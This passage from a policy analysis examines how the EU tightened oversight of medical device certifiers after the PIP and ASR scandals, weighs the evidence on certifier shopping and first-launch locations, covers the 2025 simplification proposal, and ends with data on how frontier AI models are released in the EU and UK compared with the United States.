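French courts were still deciding what TÜV owed more than a decade after the PIP recall, so the threat of damages came too late to protect the women who had the implants. Governments could also stop manufacturers from finding a lenient certifier by inspecting certifiers more closely, giving the decision to one central body, or cooperating with regulators in other countries.

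### Foreign inspectors at the certifiers

In February 2012 the European Commission and the member states agreed a joint plan to tighten controls without waiting for a new law. The first step was for each country to re-examine its own notified bodies. The Commission reported in 2014 that nearly all the countries with bodies for high-risk devices had done so by the end of 2012 and confirmed the designations. At least eight countries had ordered corrections or narrowed the range of devices a body could certify, and one body had asked to give up its designation.

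Under the plan, teams then carried out 25 voluntary joint assessments in 23 countries between January 2013 and November 2014, according to the European Commission. Each team included the home country's designating authority, experts from other countries' authorities and Commission inspectors. The standard was still the existing Directives and guidance, but outsiders now helped apply it.

By May 2014 the teams had visited 22 countries. They found between 5 and 20 failures to meet the requirements at each body. In about half the countries, the body had between one and six major failures. The teams most often found poor evidence of staff qualifications, superficial review of manufacturers' clinical evaluations, and inadequate sampling of the files for medium-risk devices. The fake hip had also exposed superficial clinical review.

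The home authorities had confirmed nearly all their high-risk certifiers only months earlier. This contrast is the best evidence that outsiders noticed problems that national supervisors had missed or tolerated. The comparison is imperfect because the national reviews focused on which devices each body was competent to assess, and some of the failures the joint teams counted were minor.

Countries suspended certifiers or restricted their work, and one certifier lost its designation entirely. At one certifier, reviewers checked 689 certificates, suspended 45 and withdrew 18, about 9% in total, according to EU Reporter's *Restoring confidence in medical devices*. Authorities ordered such checks only where they had found major shortcomings, so this share cannot be applied to Europe as a whole. A certificate can also fail for lack of documents, so the 63 devices were not necessarily dangerous.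 Some of the manufacturers may have taken their devices to another certifier.

The 25 assessments, usually one per country, covered less than a third of Europe's notified bodies. Taking part was voluntary, so a country could have put forward one of its better certifiers. Several other bodies stopped work during 2013 before anyone had announced a joint assessment of them, perhaps because they expected to fail or for commercial reasons.

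### A voice for other countries, but no veto

From late 2013, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (2013) required a joint assessment before a country could designate a notified body, extend the body's range of devices or renew its designation.

The home authority assessed the certifier against a checklist and visited its premises. Assessors from two other member states and a Commission representative took part and had to report within 45 days of the visit. Authorities in all the other countries could then read the reports and had a month to raise questions. They or the Commission could then make recommendations. The home authority still decided, but if it rejected a recommendation it had to give its reasons within two weeks.

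Most of the harm from a lenient certifier would fall on patients in other countries, and joint assessment gave some of those countries a say. The certifier's home authority could still ignore them, but it now had to do so in front of its peers.

The regulation also limited each designation to five years. Home authorities had to check certifiers with more than 100 clients at least once a year, and the others every 18 months. The official who assessed a certifier could not also decide on its designation. The Commission gained the power to investigate a certifier's competence, but if the certifier fell short, the Commission could only ask the home country to act.

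By April 2014, teams had completed five compulsory assessments, one of which ended with the home country refusing to designate a new certifier. The Commission later reviewed the compulsory assessments carried out up to January 2017 and concluded that they had helped countries interpret the criteria the same way. But the Commission was judging its own programme, and outsiders had little means of checking its conclusion. Medtech Insight's *EU MDR Focus* reports that the EU's highest court overruled the Commission on public access to parts of one team's report, while protecting the certifier's commercial interests.

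### Surprise visits to factories

Notified bodies already had the power to make surprise visits, which might have exposed PIP. Joint teams assessed 22 of these bodies between February 2013 and February 2014 and found that only five had made such visits. Another 14 had included them in their contracts or certificates but had never made one.

Competition probably discouraged unannounced visits, because a certifier that turned up without warning at its clients' factories risked losing them to one that did not. In autumn 2012, about half the member states were asking their certifiers for such visits, while others said they would wait for a Commission recommendation. This resembles the assurance problem in the two-country model, where each government is willing to be strict if it expects the other to be.

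Under the September 2013 recommendation, certifiers should make random surprise visits, test samples from production and rotate their auditors. Where a manufacturer could gain by substituting a cheaper material, certifiers should also compare the amount of raw material bought with the number of products made, a check that would have caught PIP in 2004.

Certifiers responded quickly. At meetings in April 2014, all but one of 42 notified bodies said their national authorities had asked them to take account of the recommendation. All 42 had procedures for surprise visits or were finishing them, and most had begun trials or real audits. Team-NB, a trade association of about 30 certifiers, had also made a stricter code of conduct compulsory for its members. The code did not apply to non-members, which might include the most lenient certifiers.

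The effect of the visits is much less clear. In June 2014 the Commission had no reliable information on how many had taken place or what they had achieved. The MDR later made them compulsory at least once every five years, according to Kyhlstedt. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* counts 1,090 certificates that the association's members withdrew in 2025 and lists unsatisfactory surprise audits among the reasons, so some manufacturers lost certificates because of the visits. But the total also includes companies that went out of business, refused an audit or changed certifier, and the association does not break it down by reason.

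Surprise visits also do little about a faulty design, such as that of the ASR hip.

### Every certifier applies again

The MDR required every notified body to apply for designation again, including those that had certified devices for decades. As before, the national authority made the final decision after a joint assessment. The number of notified bodies fell sharply and then recovered.

| Date | Notified bodies | What the count covers |
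|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 87 | Devices and diagnostic tests, under the Directives |
| July 2018 | 59 | Devices and diagnostic tests, under the Directives |
| February 2020 | 11 | New regulations |
| 2020 | 18 | Devices, under the MDR |
| 2022 | 36 | Devices, under the MDR |
| 2024 | 50 | Devices, under the MDR |
| February 2026 | 52 | Devices, under the MDR |

The first two figures come from *Notified Bodies (NBs)* (2018), by the European industry association MedTech Europe. Kyhlstedt gives a smaller fall, from 75 to 58, and the Commission's count for August 2011 was 78. The sources probably counted certifiers under different laws or on different dates, but MedTech Europe and Kyhlstedt both report a fall. The figure for early 2026 comes from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which also counted one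 body that could assess only diagnostic tests.

MedTech Europe linked the fall in the number of certifiers before 2018 to tighter controls and joint audits, and Kyhlstedt linked it to the scrutiny that followed the fake hip. Neither source shows how many certifiers left because they could not meet the standard. Mergers and commercial decisions must explain some of the departures.

Fewer certifiers left permanently in the second fall than the table suggests. Of the 51 bodies designated under the MDR by October 2025, 45 had already worked under the Directives. At least 14 of the 59 bodies active in 2018 had therefore not returned, but some of those were British and lost their status when the United Kingdom left the EU.

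Redesignation also limited which devices each certifier could assess. Certifiers obtained 92% of the device categories they applied for, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025). But few could assess certain highly complex devices, such as powered implants. Manufacturers of these devices have fewer certifiers to choose from and so less chance of finding a lenient one.

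For a few years, a shortage of certifiers may have discouraged certifier shopping more than any rule did. When only 11 or 18 bodies could issue the new certificates, manufacturers struggled to get an appointment with one, and a certifier with a long queue had no need to attract clients by promising leniency. But the shortage delayed good devices as well as bad ones. The EU extended the deadlines for existing devices to the end of 2027 for the riskiest and the end of 2028 for others.

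That restraint is now weaker. Manufacturers no longer see the number of device certifiers as a main problem. Of the 41 certifiers in Team-NB, two had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the new regulations by the end of 2025, while half had issued 68 or fewer. Small certifiers have good reason to want more clients, and clients still pay the fees. In a Commission survey, manufacturers reported paying an average of about €640,000 for a first quality-system certificate under the MDR. That average covers only 25 certificates and is not directly comparable with the quotations the undercover reporters received in 2012, but it shows that a single client can be worth a great deal.

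### Making a refusal follow the manufacturer

Under the Directives, manufacturers could try one certifier after another because refusals were secret. The MDR (European Parliament and Council, 2017) kept the old ban on applying to several certifiers at once and added a requirement that manufacturers tell a new certifier about any earlier refusal and any application they withdrew before a decision. Certifiers must also record refusals in Eudamed, a shared European database.

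Of these rules, this one targets certifier shopping most directly. The earlier calculation, in which ten certifiers with a 5% error rate gave a dangerous implant a 40% chance of approval, assumed that the tenth knew nothing of the nine refusals. A certifier that knows about earlier refusals will look harder, and will find it difficult to plead ignorance if patients later sue.

The rule has had two weaknesses. Until the database's section on certificates became compulsory on 28 May 2026, a certifier depended largely on the manufacturer's honesty. The duty also applies only to formal applications. The reporters with the fake hip learned which certifiers were willing by asking for quotations, and a manufacturer could do the same without leaving a record. Andrew Miller's parliamentary committee had wanted a record of every approach, which would have covered these requests.

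Little could be learned about how often certifiers refused devices under the Directives. *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* (2025) asked 40 certifiers about their decisions on high-risk devices between August 2012 and May 2021, but only 13 replied. Eleven of them had issued about 2,600 certificates and refused 327 applications, or 11% of these decisions. At least the certifiers willing to answer did refuse devices, but the survey did not establish how many of the 327 devices later obtained a certificate elsewhere.

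The same survey found that certifiers differed widely in how they handled uncertain evidence. Only three of the 13 had ever issued a certificate with restrictions or a required follow-up study. One described approving three promising devices on condition that the manufacturer study them further. It later cancelled one certificate, lifted the conditions on another and let the third study continue. Some certifiers were therefore demanding the kind of study that Kramer and colleagues believed they had no power to require. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid such a study could go to any of the ten certifiers that had never imposed such conditions.

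By February 2026, certifiers had received about 31,900 applications under the MDR and refused 989, or 3%. Most refusals had little to do with safety. Of 1,149 refusals the Commission examined, 55% occurred because the certifier was not authorised to assess that type of device, and 16% because the application was incomplete. Those manufacturers had a legitimate reason to try another certifier. Once the database holds enough refusals with their reasons, researchers should be able to measure certifier shopping directly for the first time by tracking which certifiers later approve refused devices.

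### What the Commission found in 2025

The Commission's evaluation of December 2025 reported no major safety crisis since the new regulations were introduced. This is encouraging but weak evidence that they work. The MDR had applied for only four and a half years, and the faults in PIP's implants and the ASR hip took about seven years to emerge. Most devices on sale were still "legacy" products certified under the Directives. The Commission accepted that it could not estimate what would have happened without the reform, because it lacked consistent data and many years had passed between designing the new rules and implementing them.

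Supervision remained uneven. Once a certifier is designated, its national authority supervises it without direct central oversight. Authorities use different procedures and reach different results, and the number of faults they raise during designation varies widely between countries. The Commission judged coordination between them insufficient. More manufacturers denied than accepted that certifiers' assessments had become more consistent since the Directives, though manufacturers have an interest in complaining about the new rules. Inconsistent assessments give manufacturers a reason to shop for a certifier.

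Designating a certifier under the MDR took 1,041 days on average, or nearly three years. The two slowest steps were approving the certifier's plan for correcting its faults, which took a median of 245 days, and waiting for a national decision after the joint international team had given its opinion on that plan, which took a median of 197. The national authority and the certifier controlled both steps, so the international teams were not the main cause of the delay. The process was getting faster, and the most recently designated certifier had needed 745 days.

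Countries also contributed experts to the joint teams unequally, and the number a country supplied was not consistently related to the number of certifiers it hosted. Some countries could therefore gain certification business while others did much of the inspecting.

Transparency requirements improved more than actual disclosure. Makers of high-risk and implantable devices must now publish a summary of the evidence on safety and performance. Surgeons could have learned a good deal about the ASR from such a summary. The Commission found that publication rates for these summaries appeared low, but 18 of the 20 countries with MDR certifiers had published a summary of how they monitored those certifiers.

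The stricter system also had drawbacks for patients. A new certificate covering both the product and the quality system usually took 13 to 24 months to obtain. Some manufacturers withdrew devices for rare diseases and for children, and others moved their first launches to the United States. A rule that keeps dangerous implants off the market can also harm patients if it removes a useful device that nobody replaces.

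### One decision for the whole market

The EU handles many medicines differently. A company with a new cancer drug must apply to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose committee includes experts from every member state. The committee appoints two of its members to lead the assessment, so the company cannot choose its reviewers. The Commission then grants or refuses a single authorisation for the whole EU. This route is compulsory for biotechnology products, medicines for rare diseases and new substances for several major illnesses, including HIV and diabetes.

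A refusal matters as much as an approval because it closes the entire EU market. The company can ask for a re-examination or return with better evidence, but it cannot take the same file to another EU country. In the numerical example, the dangerous product's chance of approval falls from 40% to 5%.

One lenient certifier could already open every country in the single market to a medical device, so the common objection that central authorisation lets one mistake expose every country has little force for European devices. The objection is fair when the alternative is independent national decisions. Mistaken refusals are a better reason for concern about central authorisation, because patients throughout the EU would have to wait for a good product, whereas the device rules let its manufacturer try a second certifier if the first misjudges it.

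Companies can still choose between agencies for medicines outside the compulsory list, which include many generics. They can ask one national agency to lead the assessment and then seek recognition of its decision in other countries. Agencies earn fees for this work. The sociologists John Abraham and Graham Lewis, who studied the system in the 1990s, described agencies competing for applications, partly by offering faster reviews. This suggests that companies and agencies respond to choice wherever the law allows it, but it does not show that the agencies approved worse medicines.

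The national route still has protections that device certification lacks. The lead agency is a public authority, and the other countries receive its assessment before they authorise the medicine. Any of them can object if they see a potentially serious risk to public health. If the countries cannot settle the disagreement, they refer it to the EMA. No foreign authority had a comparable chance to object before a device received its CE marking.

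Workload is the main practical argument against central approval for devices. MedTech Europe estimated in 2018 that Europe had 500,000 devices on the market, while the EMA recommends roughly a hundred medicines a year. But central review need not cover low-risk products such as sticking plasters. By February 2026, seven years after the first certifier was designated under the MDR, certifiers had issued about 3,300 first-time product certificates under the regulation, mostly for the riskiest devices. Reviewing fewer than 500 of these a year would still be several times the EMA's workload for new medicines, but it would not be impossible.

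The MDR took a small step in this direction by letting panels of independent experts examine a certifier's clinical assessment of certain high-risk devices before it issues the certificate, though the certifier still makes the decision. Certifiers submitted 77 cases in 2024, including diagnostic tests, but the panels had issued only 31 opinions since they began.

Under central review, manufacturers cannot choose their certifier, but they can still choose between legal categories or launch first in another part of the world. DePuy could not take its rejected hip to a second American regulator, yet it got a related version cleared through the easier 510(k) route.

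### Shared warnings

Once an unsafe device is on sale, other countries can limit the damage if they hear about it quickly, but official notice of the PIP recall took four weeks to reach all the member states. In July 2012, national authorities began holding monthly telephone conferences on dangerous devices, and by April 2014 they had discussed 72 cases. They also exchanged 1,029 written alerts in 2013, nearly 50% more than in 2011.

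Four member states proposed 75% of the cases for discussion, and two sent 60% of the written alerts. Five countries had never joined a call. Some small countries may have had fewer incidents to report, but many authorities admitted that they lacked the staff to look for problems before someone complained. Only ten countries joined a major pilot project to inspect devices together, and six reported full results.

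Participation later widened when an EU-funded project brought 18 countries together between October 2016 and January 2020 to share training and methods for checking devices on the market (JAMS, 2021).

An alert also does not oblige another country to act. The Commission found that authorities sometimes reacted differently to the same problem, so that one country banned a device while others left it on sale. More alerts could mean authorities were cooperating better or more devices were failing, and none of these figures measures how many patients avoided harm.

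Beyond the EU, the larger regulators cooperate through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group that writes common guidance and runs an exchange of recall notices. In 2014 its members included the EU, the United States, China, Japan, Brazil, Canada and Australia. The Commission said that year that confidentiality rules still delayed or blocked some of the recall information. The forum cannot order a recall or require members to adopt its guidance, so it can reduce differences between their rules only if governments want to.

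### Sharing inspections

If a manufacturer sells in many countries, several regulators may inspect the same factory. The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) lets regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States use a single audit of the manufacturer's quality system. Each country still decides for itself whether to allow the device on sale.

The EU is only an observer in MDSAP, but 13 of its notified bodies also carry out the program's audits. The Commission reports that certifiers have issued more than 1,600 European certificates after audits that covered both systems. Clients of Team-NB members held 3,059 MDSAP certificates at the end of 2025.

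These figures measure savings and popularity, not safety. MDSAP shares the weakness of the European system in that the manufacturer chooses and pays its auditor. But five regulators supervise the auditors and can read the same audit report, so more people could notice a lenient audit. The number of certificates doesn't show whether factories that passed these audits had fewer recalls than others, which would be useful to know.

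### How reliance spreads a decision

Relying on another country's approval goes further than sharing an audit. Suppose ten countries each spend 1,000 hours reviewing an implant. If one does the full review and the other nine each spend 100 hours checking its report, the total falls from 10,000 hours to 1,900. Small countries gain most, since they may not have the specialists to do a full review.

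The effect on safety depends on who chooses the lead regulator. Suppose each of the ten regulators independently has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a particular dangerous implant.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one country approves it | Average number of countries where it is sold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate reviews | 40% | 0.5 |
| All ten rely on one fixed regulator | 5% | 0.5 |
| All ten accept approval from any of the ten | 40% | 4 |

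When countries all rely on one fixed regulator, mistakes are rarer but each one exposes more countries, so the average number of countries exposed stays the same. That average becomes eight times as high if the manufacturer can apply to each regulator in turn and use any one approval everywhere. The CE marking created this arrangement inside Europe, except that manufacturers applied to certifiers instead of regulators.

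European decisions also affected which devices were approved elsewhere. According to a European Commission consultation, 125 other jurisdictions relied on the CE marking for medical devices. Most high-risk devices approved in Australia had gone through European assessment, so unless Australia added its own checks, its approvals could be no more reliable than those of the certifiers it trusted. Its joint replacement registry could, however, reveal problems with implants after approval.

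The Commission also notes that delays under the MDR have led some countries to accept approvals from other regulators as well as European ones. This protects their patients from shortages, but unless all the accepted regulators are equally strict, it also gives manufacturers more opportunity to seek the easiest approval.

News of a refusal rarely reaches other regulators as readily as news of an approval. The FDA refused PIP's saline-filled breast implants in 2000, and TÜV said nobody had told it. A country can rely on foreign approvals more safely if it asks about refusals elsewhere, accepts approvals only from regulators with strict standards, and keeps the power to reject or withdraw a device itself. Each check takes some of the time that reliance was meant to save.

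### Which measures have the best evidence

No study has compared certifier shopping before and after any of these measures, so they are ranked below by how directly the evidence on each relates to certifier shopping.

| Rank | Measure | Evidence that it reduced arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joint assessments of certifiers | Moderate: removed or restricted weak certifiers and led to the loss of certificates |
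| 2 | Redesignation under the MDR | Limited: fewer certifiers with narrower powers, but uneven supervision |
| 3 | Central authorisation | Strong in logic, with little measurement |
| 4 | Disclosure of earlier refusals | Well aimed, but too new to judge |
| 5 | Surprise factory visits | Some lost certificates; no evidence on the choice of certifier |
| 6 | Shared alerts and audits | Evidence of activity only |
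| 7 | Reliance | None; it can make arbitrage more rewarding |

Central authorisation ranks third, although in theory it should work best, since a manufacturer cannot shop among certifiers when there is only one. The EU never tried it for devices, and medicines differ from devices in too many other ways for a direct comparison. Surprise visits and alerts rank low because they address fraud and slow recalls rather than certifier shopping or unsafe launches. They may still have prevented more injuries than some higher-ranked measures.

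Devices also launched early because the Directives required less evidence than the FDA did, and none of the measures that acted on certifiers addressed this. The MDR raised the evidence requirement and reformed the certifiers at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to any later improvement in safety.

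## Where first launches went after Europe tightened its rules

The MDR offers a rough test of whether the strictness of rules affects where manufacturers launch first. From May 2021 Europe required more evidence than before, while the United States made no comparable change. If manufacturers had been launching first in Europe because its rules were easier, more of them should have launched first elsewhere after the change.

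### What manufacturers reported

In 2024 the industry association MedTech Europe asked manufacturers where they preferred to seek first approval for a new device before and after the MDR applied. Its presentation to European officials, *European Regulations on Medical Technologies* (2024), gives the answers of 64 large firms and 74 small and medium-sized ones.

| First choice | Large firms, before | Large firms, after | Smaller firms, before | Smaller firms, after |
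|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 72% | 39% | 77% | 58% |
| United States | 14% | 44% | 13% | 23% |
| United Kingdom | 2% | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| Elsewhere | 12% | 14% | 9% | 15% |

The EU's share fell by 33 percentage points among large firms and 19 points among smaller ones, so the number of firms choosing the EU dropped by about 46% and 25%. The presentation mislabels the point changes as reductions of 33% and 19%, and the trade press repeated the mistake. Citeline's *Study*, for example, reported that the number of device manufacturers choosing the EU had dropped by those percentages. Even after this drop, the United States led Europe among large firms by only about three companies, and smaller firms still preferred Europe by more than two to one.

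MedTech Europe's respondents had a reason to exaggerate, because the association was campaigning for changes to the MDR and asked for them in the same presentation. According to MedTech Europe (2025), they answered in April and May 2024. If they gave both sets of preferences then, the "before" figures depend on their memory of about three years earlier. The percentages also count each firm once, however many devices it launched. The survey has a bias in the other direction too, because it covered manufacturers that sold in the EU and so missed any firm that had already given up on Europe.

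*For Cutting-Edge Innovations, the US Pulls Ahead of the EU*, by Johnson, McCaney and colleagues, reports similar results from an earlier American survey. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and the Boston Consulting Group questioned more than 100 senior executives about 105 devices approved between 2010 and 2021. In the survey, 89% of companies said they would prioritise American approval in future, and 23% of companies with a CE-marked product planned to seek approval in Japan and China before Europe. However, a company can prioritise a market without launching there first, and these executives knew the MDR only from its earliest period, when manufacturers struggled to find a certifier.

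The FDA openly competed for first launches. According to the trade news site MedTech Dive, it had set a target of making the United States the priority market for developers of novel devices. The FDA found that almost two-thirds of these developers planned to launch in America first or at the same time as in other major markets. That figure doesn't show how many planned to launch in America before anywhere else, or how many actually did.

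In the UCLA survey, 88% of executives found the FDA's guidance on "breakthrough" devices at least somewhat clear, and 75% expected the breakthrough programme to bring devices to patients earlier. More than half also thought the programme supported more flexible study designs. That flexibility could lead to better-designed trials or to weaker evidence, and executives' approval does not show which.

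### Strictness, delay and the size of the market

Manufacturers would probably have launched fewer devices first in Europe even if the MDR had only made certification slower. Suppose early European sales earn a manufacturer €4 million a year, and preparing a separate European launch ahead of the American one costs €5 million. A three-year head start earns €12 million, but a one-year head start earns less than the launch costs. Queues and paperwork shorten the head start just as stricter evidence requirements do, so either may lead the manufacturer to launch in America first, even though Europe still requires less evidence.

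The executives' complaints were largely about delay and uncertainty. MedTech Dive reports that 62% of them called the American route for standard devices predictable, while 22% said the same of the European one. A small company with enough money for 20 months might reasonably choose a review that reliably takes 18 months over one that averages 15 but sometimes takes 30.

Manufacturers told MedTech Europe that certifying a quality system took 19.5 months on average. The review itself took 49% of that time, and preliminaries and issuing the certificate took the rest. In a Commission survey in late 2024, however, most certifiers said a new certificate took 12 to 18 months and that manufacturers spent most of that time revising their own documents, according to IPN's *EU Survey Highlights Certification Bottlenecks Under MDR and IVDR*. Stricter rules could have caused some of those revisions,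 since a manufacturer with too little clinical evidence has to gather more.

The cost figures are ambiguous in the same way. In MedTech Europe's survey, certifying a device's technical file cost an average of about €176,000 in certifiers' fees and €3.4 million in manufacturers' staff time, though the answers varied widely. Some of that staff time may have gone into collecting evidence that protects patients, and some into filling in forms.

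Britain left the EU before the MDR applied, and Great Britain kept its 2002 regulations, which put the old Directives into British law. Only 3% of large firms and 4% of smaller ones named it as their first choice, far fewer than would be expected if manufacturers simply looked for the easiest rules. The British market is small, and lenient regulation evidently did not make up for that. The United States offered a large market and a more predictable review.

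Reimbursement, the payment a health system makes for an approved device, was the most common barrier to innovation in the UCLA survey, named by 55 of 73 chief executives and regulatory leaders. Johnson and colleagues also mention pressure on European prices. A manufacturer might therefore have moved its first launch to America for reasons that had little to do with the MDR.

The shortage of certifiers has eased since 2020, which could help to separate these explanations. If queues drove manufacturers away, some should be returning, whereas a lasting preference for America would point to evidence requirements, costs or the market itself. MedTech Europe found that by 2024 manufacturers worried less about finding a certifier but still worried about costs and timelines, which suggests the shortage was only part of the problem.

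### Launches instead of intentions

Kadakia and colleagues' study of high-risk devices approved by the FDA is better evidence than the surveys because it recorded actual launches. It found that American-first launches rose between 2013 and 2023, which fits the surveys, but figures for only those two years cannot show whether the rise began before the MDR applied.

The study can show little of any fall in European first launches because its sample includes only devices with American approval. Devices that launched abroad first typically won that approval about five years later, so one launched in Europe in 2022 would not enter such a sample until about 2027.

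Certification figures show that manufacturers had not abandoned Europe. Al-Faruque (2024), in *Experts*, reports that certifiers had received 13,177 applications under the MDR by June 2023, and IPN puts the total above 25,000 by late 2024. But many of these applications were for devices already on sale that needed new certificates, and the figures do not show whether a device had launched elsewhere first.

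The main evidence that launches moved to America is therefore what companies said they preferred. A shift is plausible, especially for large firms, but its size is uncertain. Researchers could measure it by following a sample of new devices from development and recording when each was first sold in every major market.

### What the Commission proposed

On 16 December 2025, without waiting for such data, the European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules, partly to make European industry more competitive. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report for ministers, links the proposal to a Commission strategy that warned of losing competitiveness in devices to other regions. The report also cites shortages and the withdrawal of critical devices from the European market.

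Several of the changes would loosen requirements on manufacturers. The following come from the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, which it wrote because the new rules would apply in Northern Ireland.

| Requirement | Under the MDR | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a certificate | Five years at most | Usually no limit, with periodic reviews |
| Reporting a serious incident, in less urgent cases | Within 15 days | Within 30 days |
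| Safety update reports, two highest risk classes | Every year | In the first year, then every two years |
| Safety update reports, class IIa | At least every two years | Only when necessary |
| Reusable surgical instruments, some software and accessories to powered implants | Current risk class | A lower risk class |

Manufacturers would still have to report a public health threat within two days, and a death or serious deterioration in a patient's health within ten.

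The proposal would also accept more kinds of clinical evidence, including data from similar devices and from methods that don't involve patients. British officials expected this to reduce the need for clinical studies. For implants, this change matters more than the reporting deadlines. DePuy sold the ASR hip in America on the basis of its similarity to earlier hips, and only results from patients revealed the fault.

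Changes to reporting can also harm patients, but mainly when no other warning arrives first. If an implant sells 10,000 units a year, withdrawing it 15 days later would expose about 400 more patients. If an annual safety report would have been the first sign of trouble, waiting another year for it could expose up to 10,000 more.

The proposal would tighten supervision of certifiers. Joint assessment teams would help monitor certifiers after designation as well as before, which would address the uneven national supervision that the Commission's 2025 evaluation found. The European Medicines Agency would support coordination between national authorities, and panels of independent experts would have a larger role.

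The Commission would also gain the power to set the level and structure of certifiers' fees. Common fees would stop certifiers from competing on price, though they could still compete on speed or leniency. Some member states worried that reduced fees for small manufacturers would threaten certifiers' finances, especially small certifiers'.

The proposal would limit how the EU AI Act applies to devices that contain AI, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is in a device that needs a certifier's approval, so the manufacturer must satisfy both the Act and the MDR. The Commission wants device law to be the single framework, and wants the power to add AI requirements to it later. The proposal's full title includes an amendment to the AI Act's list of product laws (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices*, a briefing from the European Parliament's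 research service). Manufacturers would no longer have to prove some things twice, but patients' protection would depend on which requirements the Commission added and how soon. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models would not change.

### Parliament, Council and the objections

The proposal had not become law by early December 2026. Health ministers agreed the Council's negotiating position on 8 December, according to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026), a Cypriot news report. Parliament's public health committee had also adopted its position, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported. The committee's text largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament aimed to vote in early 2027 and would then have to agree a final text with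 the Council. British officials expected adoption in the second quarter of that year.

Industry's arguments concern predictability and cost. MedTech Europe had asked for firmer timelines, a faster route for breakthrough devices and a single body to oversee the whole system. The Commission expects its changes to save €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices*.

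Doctors shared some of these complaints, and the BioMed Alliance of medical societies had already criticised certifiers as unpredictable. Governments worried about supply, and during the ministers' debate in June, Greece wanted a quick agreement to prevent shortages and send a signal to the market, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices*.

The main safety objection is that modest changes could do more harm together than each would alone. Several member states raised this in the Council, asking for a careful balance between checks before launch and monitoring afterwards. Parliament had earlier passed a resolution calling for a thorough impact assessment before any revision. According to *S&Ds*, a press release from Parliament's centre-left S&D Group, the group's members had fought off centre-right calls to abolish recertification without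 such an assessment. The Commission then proposed to end routine recertification. It made no impact assessment, on the grounds that the law's key features would stay the same. It estimated the savings but made no comparable assessment of the harm to patients.

On the day ministers agreed their position, the TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, welcomed parts of it but warned of gaps in safety. Its *Medizinprodukte* objects to fewer independent checks and weaker requirements for AI, and suggests lighter checks only for manufacturers with a proven record. The association's members earn fees from independent checks, so their commercial interest can favour frequent inspections, even though competition for clients may discourage them from failing anyone.

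### A race to the bottom, or repairs to a slow system

In a race to the bottom, jurisdictions fear losing business and loosen their rules in turn. European governments did have that fear, but there is little evidence that jurisdictions responded to one another by loosening their rules. The FDA tried to attract manufacturers, but the surveys do not show that it lowered its standard of proof to do so. Europe had just raised its own requirements sharply, and the proposal would reverse only part of that increase. Closer supervision of certifiers also fits poorly with an attempt to attract launches through leniency.

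In its memorandum, the UK government lists several points on which the EU would become less strict than Great Britain, including certificate length and incident reporting, and says the British regulator is considering similar changes. On reporting, officials mentioned the complexity of following two sets of rules, which suggests they want to harmonise more than they fear losing launches. Whatever the motive, patients could end up with less protection. Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices without further checks until June 2030 and consulted in 2026 on doing so indefinitely, so looser EU rules would affect British patients even if Britain kept its own rules unchanged.

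Europe could probably cut some of the system's delay without reducing safety. By MedTech Europe's figures, certifying a quality system takes 19.5 months, and about ten of those fall outside the review. Halving those ten months would save about five and leave the review unchanged. Wider use of data from similar devices is different, because it could change what is known about an implant before surgeons use it.

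Certifiers' records could show which requirements are worth keeping. Ending five-yearly recertification is a sensible correction if it has rarely uncovered a dangerous device, but gives up real protection to save money if certifiers have often found serious faults that way. The same test applies to annual safety reports, and the Commission could ask certifiers for figures on both before the law changes.

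After the law changes, researchers could compare recall and revision rates for similar devices approved under the old and new rules, allowing for how many patients received each. The comparison would need several years of follow-up, since faults like the ASR's emerge slowly. Governments' behaviour would provide evidence sooner. If Britain or the United States cut its own evidence requirements and cited launches lost to Europe as the reason, that would look much more like a race to the bottom than anything in the record so far.

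## Where frontier AI models are released first, and why

Developers of frontier AI models usually release them in the United States and Europe on the same day, whereas makers of high-risk medical devices often launched in Europe about three years before the United States. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in the UK, and released the rest at the same time.

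Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. Among models that led the world at the time, GovAI found one notable delay. Europeans waited 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus app in 2024, although European developers could use the model through its API from the first day. The UK never waited for the leading model.

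These figures compare only three markets. Even a "global" release leaves out countries such as China, where OpenAI does not offer its models. All four companies are American, and the study measured delays from the American launch, so it was not designed to find models released first in Europe.

### Releases in 2025 and 2026

When developers limit a release, they usually say which types of customer get access and seldom publish a list of countries. Of the releases below, only the two from early 2025 were clearly different for Europeans.

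| Release | Date | First users | Later users | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research feature | February 2025 | Top-tier subscribers outside Europe | European subscribers | Regulatory delays, according to press reports |
| Meta's Llama 4, open weights | 5 April 2025 | Anyone except people and firms based in the EU | None added | EU regulation, judging by Meta's earlier statements |
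| Mistral Large 3, open weights | December 2025 | Anyone | – | No limit |
| All public models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | January–May 2026 | US, EU and UK together | – | No limit |
| Anthropic's Mythos | April 2026 | Selected partners | – | Hacking ability |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind | By May 2026 | Selected organisations | – | Trusted-access programmes |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | By June 2026 | The public, including foreign users | – | No limit at launch |
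| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | About 20 companies | Worldwide, 9 July | US government request |
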